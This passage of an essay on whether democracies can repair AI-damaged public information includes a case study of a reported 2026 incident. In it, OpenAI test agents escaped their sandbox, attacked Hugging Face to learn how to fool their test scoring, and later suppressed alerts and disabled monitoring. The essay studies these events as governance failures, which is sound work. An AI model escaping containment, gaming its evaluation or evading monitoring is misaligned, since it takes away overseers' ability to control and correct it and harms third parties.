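Better information among the ruler's supporters does not necessarily help either. Gilli and Li (2021) studied the group whose support keeps a dictator in power, such as generals or senior party members. While these supporters are unsure what kind of ruler they have, he has a reason to govern well and protect his reputation. Once they know, good behaviour can no longer improve their opinion of him, and he may govern worse. Repression can also make a ruler govern worse. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*,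 argue that it makes losing power worse for him, which leads him to choose loyal subordinates over competent ones. An AI adviser might be more competent than those subordinates, but the ruler could demand loyalty from it too.

Autocracies sometimes reverse bad policies. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's strict COVID-19 rules, and it dropped most of the rules within weeks. The protests were not the only reason, because the virus was spreading anyway and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. But the policy's harm had been visible for months, so the government had not lacked information. If public pressure was decisive, AI may make such reversals less likely, because facial recognition helps governments prevent this kind of protest.

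Mistakes with advanced AI would test rulers in the same way. An autocrat would want to know at once about an AI system that might disobey orders, because it could threaten his position. He would have much less reason to fix one that wrongly marked thousands of people as criminals or denied them medical treatment, unless their anger could still affect him.

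## Will democracies repair these channels before they are needed?

Someone can accept all the evidence about fakes, chatbots and closing newspapers and still expect democracies to keep their advantage, because damage to public information is itself a mistake, and democracies are good at correcting mistakes. Reporters can expose fake letters to a council, voters can demand better protection, and legislators can change the law. An autocrat who benefits from public confusion has little reason to end it.

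People in democracies have noticed the problem. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus 2026) reports that in summer 2025, 57 percent of Californians were "very concerned" about deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections, and only 8 percent were very confident they could tell real content from fake. Democracies have also exposed particular abuses, such as the changes to Grok and the millions of fake comments on net neutrality.

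### When repair depends on what is broken

People have to use the damaged channels to repair them, which is a problem for this reply. Suppose a contractor has flooded the city council with fake letters praising the cheap water treatment. To fix this, a reporter has to discover the fraud, residents have to believe her, and the council has to learn that real residents want better checks. If the newspaper has closed, nobody investigates. If residents doubt every recording, they may dismiss one in which the contractor admits the fraud. If residents write to the council, it can't tell their letters from the fakes.

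This circle is vicious only if the damage is severe enough or happens fast enough. To see why, suppose that the quality of public information runs from 0 to 100, and that AI removes a fixed number of points each year while society restores

repair = 0.4 × quality × (100 − quality) / 100.

Repair is fastest at a quality of 50, when society restores 10 points a year. It is slow near 100, because there is little to fix, and near 0, because people can no longer find out what is wrong or agree on a remedy.

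| Points AI removes each year | Where quality settles | Level below which it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 11 |
| 8 | 72 | 28 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 0 | No level is safe |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two ways a democracy could fail. AI might do more damage each year than society can repair even at its fastest, as in the last row. Or a shock might push quality below the point of recovery. If AI does 8 points of damage a year, a society where quality has settled at 72 can recover from a loss of 40 points but not from a loss of 45.

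Recovery can also be slow, even when the society is in no danger of collapse. If AI removes only 4 points a year and a shock lowers quality to 40, the society needs six years to get back above 70.

The model treats public information as a single channel, which makes repair look harder than it often is. New York's attorney general, for example, could investigate the fake net neutrality comments without relying on those comments. People have more trouble repairing damage they cannot see. They are more likely to notice a flood of fake videos than the absence of an investigation that a closed newspaper would have published. Repair is unlikely when the people in charge of it benefit from the damage, as governments often do.

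### A decline that began before generative AI

Governments were damaging public information long before chatbots existed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the judgments of thousands of experts to score countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with civil liberties and limits on the government's power. The world's population-weighted average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen 30 percent, to about its 1978 level. The unweighted average has fallen much less, about 10 percent since 2012, because the decline has been worst in populous countries such as India.

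Press freedom has also declined. The average score of the 180 countries and territories in Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) is the lowest in the index's 25-year history. In 2002, 20 percent of the world's people lived in countries with "good" press freedom, compared with less than 1 percent now. The share of countries in the two worst categories has risen from 13.7 to 52.2 percent.

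Generative AI cannot have caused most of this decline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nearly two decades after the population-weighted democracy score peaked. The number of countries becoming less democratic reached a record 50 in 2021 and had dropped to 44 by 2025. Some countries, such as Russia, left this count only after becoming stable autocracies, so the drop is not necessarily good news.

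Much of the damage to the press comes directly from governments. Nord and colleagues found that media censorship was the most common tactic, used by 32 of the 44 governments. Reporters Without Borders blames restrictive laws, violence, hostile politicians, weak finances and poorly regulated online platforms, and does not mention AI in its statement on the 2026 index.

These figures weaken the claim that AI is the threat to democracies' ability to correct mistakes, but they don't show that this ability is any safer. If governments have already weakened the press, a society may be closer to the point where it cannot recover even before AI does any damage.

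The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has declined unusually fast. In 2025 it ceased to be a liberal democracy on Nord and colleagues' measure for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in more than a century, while its scores for elections stayed stable. Americans can still vote out a government, but Congress has become a weaker check between elections, when it would be most needed to deal with a fast-moving problem with AI.

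Some countries do recover. Of the 18 that were becoming more democratic in 2025, 10 were reversing an earlier decline, and Nord and colleagues count Brazil and Poland among the recoveries. Hungary may be another. They classified it as an autocracy in 2025, but Péter Magyar won its parliamentary election in April 2026, according to UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index*. Voters removed a government that had spent years weakening the press, although it is too early to know how far the press will recover.

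Many democracies elsewhere have also failed to repair themselves. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of the report, 28 of the 44 declining countries were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are now autocracies. Countries leave the list when they recover or settle into stable autocracy, so this 54 percent share is not the chance that a declining democracy will collapse. AI contributed little to the start of most of these democracies' declines.

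### Elections, laws and forecasts

How much time democracies have to repair these channels depends on how soon AI surpasses human experts, and forecasts differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it soon and has repeatedly brought its dates forward. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a leading company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

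The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. This panel and the earlier forecasters were predicting different milestones, but both are demanding, and the difference in wording is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts don't reflect AI's progress since then.

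Americans elected a Congress in November 2026 and will next elect one in November 2028. If AI surpasses top experts before 2028, they will not have had another national election in which to respond, whereas they will have had five presidential elections if it happens in 2047.

Legislation is often no faster. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he signed a second bill the next year, after legislators softened it to overcome industry opposition. The law took effect in January 2026, about two years after the first bill was introduced.

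The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It originally set August 2026 as the date for its labelling duties, more than five years after the proposal. An amendment in July 2026 postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In Canada, a proposed AI law never passed, as Kalniņa and Noyes note in *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI*.

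Democracies will therefore have to rely mostly on their existing laws and institutions if the shortest forecasts are right, but if the longest are right, they will have time to pass a bad law, see it fail and replace it.

### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested how quickly existing institutions can respond to a serious AI failure. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, on a set of hacking problems. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. The table draws on the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and on later announcements. It counts from 11 July, when the attack began.

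| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents were responsible | 10 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | 44 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 81 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

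The attack was detected because its victim, Hugging Face, was paying attention. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down by itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were the attackers until 20 July. The events that led to the attack had begun in May, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

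The public learned of the attack quickly, but the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. California's new law requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. When the law applies, companies report to a state office, not to the public. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret for long.

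Failures that stay inside a company are easier to hide. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

An outside investigation improved the public's understanding of the attack. News reports had commonly said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. This matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully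 would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

However, OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation. It set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators spent six days at its offices. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI was very forthcoming, but they acknowledge that, while editing the report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

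Officials began to put pressure on OpenAI within about six weeks. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went further and sued, asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

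OpenAI says it has already isolated its tests more strictly and now watches its agents more closely. But the problem was not over in October, when the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that OpenAI and three other leading companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers.

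The case partly supports both sides. A free press, a company willing to publish its findings and officials in several states all did their part. But California took 128 days just to file a lawsuit, nearly a quarter of the time between the break-in and the end of 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could surpass top experts before a court decides the case.

The delays came from OpenAI's poor monitoring, its control over what outsiders could see, and a law that did not cover the incident. Fakes, chatbots and AI swarms do not seem to have caused them. In this case, the difficulty of seeing inside a private company mattered more than AI's damage to public information. But a single case cannot show how often correction works, especially one that became known because the agents attacked another company. If they had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have found out.

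### Which repairs are likely to work

George and Klaus describe current efforts to protect democracy from AI as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". Few have good evidence behind them.

Independent audits are among the repairs with the best evidence, because Brazil's random audits changed how people voted. Brazil's auditors did not need a mayor's permission, though, whereas METR's investigators needed OpenAI's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the investigations. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested legally requiring companies to accept investigators after serious incidents and give them the kind of access that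 American investigators have after plane crashes.

Random inspections could reveal a pattern of failures even if they missed most of the individual ones. Suppose a company loses control of agents 80 times in a year, and inspectors examine a random tenth of its tests. They would have only a 10 percent chance of examining any given incident, but they would almost certainly examine at least one (1 − 0.9⁸⁰, or 99.98 percent). If they recognised only half of the incidents they examined, they would still have a 98 percent chance of recognising at least one. Recognising incidents may be hard, because Wijk and colleagues had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

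The evidence for **public funding for news** is strong but indirect. Several studies have found that local reporting makes officials more responsive or less wasteful, but they did not test whether subsidised reporting does the same. It need not be expensive. Two reporters in each of the 238 American counties without a local source of news would cost about $48 million a year, at $100,000 per reporter. That is about a third of what sponsors had spent by October on 2026 midterm ads that used AI. Licensing deals and competition cases may also bring publishers some money, but little of it is likely to reach places that have no newspaper left.

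A government that funds news can also cut the funding. Reporters Without Borders says American cuts closed, suspended or shrank international broadcasters such as Voice of America and Radio Free Asia in countries where they were among the last reliable sources. The European Media Freedom Act is meant to protect public broadcasters' independence, but the organisation says bills in member states regularly undermine it. Public funding is therefore safest when an independent body distributes it under rules that a government cannot quickly change.

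Provenance marks, which record where a picture or recording came from, are sound in theory, but there is little evidence that they work. Marchal and colleagues propose such systems, along with "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience, but do not present either as a tested remedy. Marks help only if someone checks them, and most chatbots do not. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content recognisable to software and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but these duties are too new for researchers to have measured much. Honest publishers are likely to comply, but a foreign intelligence service has no reason to.

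**Training people to recognise fakes** has had disappointing results. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s quiz on AI pictures had no lasting effect on worry or trust, and training that only makes people more suspicious could add to the liar's dividend. Teaching people to find the original source of a claim would avoid that problem, and the skill would still be useful once people can't tell AI images from real ones by eye.

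### Repairs that give governments power over speech

Some remedies could damage public information more than AI does. Reporters Without Borders notes that the authorities in Türkiye regularly use charges of "disinformation" to imprison journalists. Tunisia's decree against "false information" has in effect made it a crime for journalists to criticise the government. Both laws are worded in ways that would seem reasonable in a law against deepfakes. If a mayor could decide which reports about the water were false, the newspaper that printed the doctor's results might be the first to face charges.

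Courts, too, can abuse such powers or use them to stop a real abuse. According to George and Klaus, a Russian operation that used AI and other digital tools reportedly influenced the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, and a court annulled the result. The court acted within two weeks, far faster than most legislatures could have. But it also cancelled millions of genuine votes, and Romanians did not vote again until May 2025. A court loyal to the government could use the same power to cancel an election the government had lost.

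Governments can avoid much of this danger by regulating what companies disclose instead of judging what citizens say. A regulator can enforce a duty to report escaped agents by finding out whether an escape happened, without having to decide which political claims are true, as it would under a ban on political falsehoods. A government could still use disclosure rules to harass a company it dislikes, but journalists would remain free to publish whatever they found.

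Secrecy laws could prevent even that. Reporters Without Borders found that the legal conditions for journalism had worsened in 110 of 180 countries and territories in the past year, partly because governments were abusing national security laws. The trend is strongest in autocracies but has also spread to democracies. As AI becomes more important to armies and intelligence services, governments will have more reason to classify its failures. Even if a company reported every escaped AI agent to the authorities, as the law required, a journalist who told the public could then go to prison.
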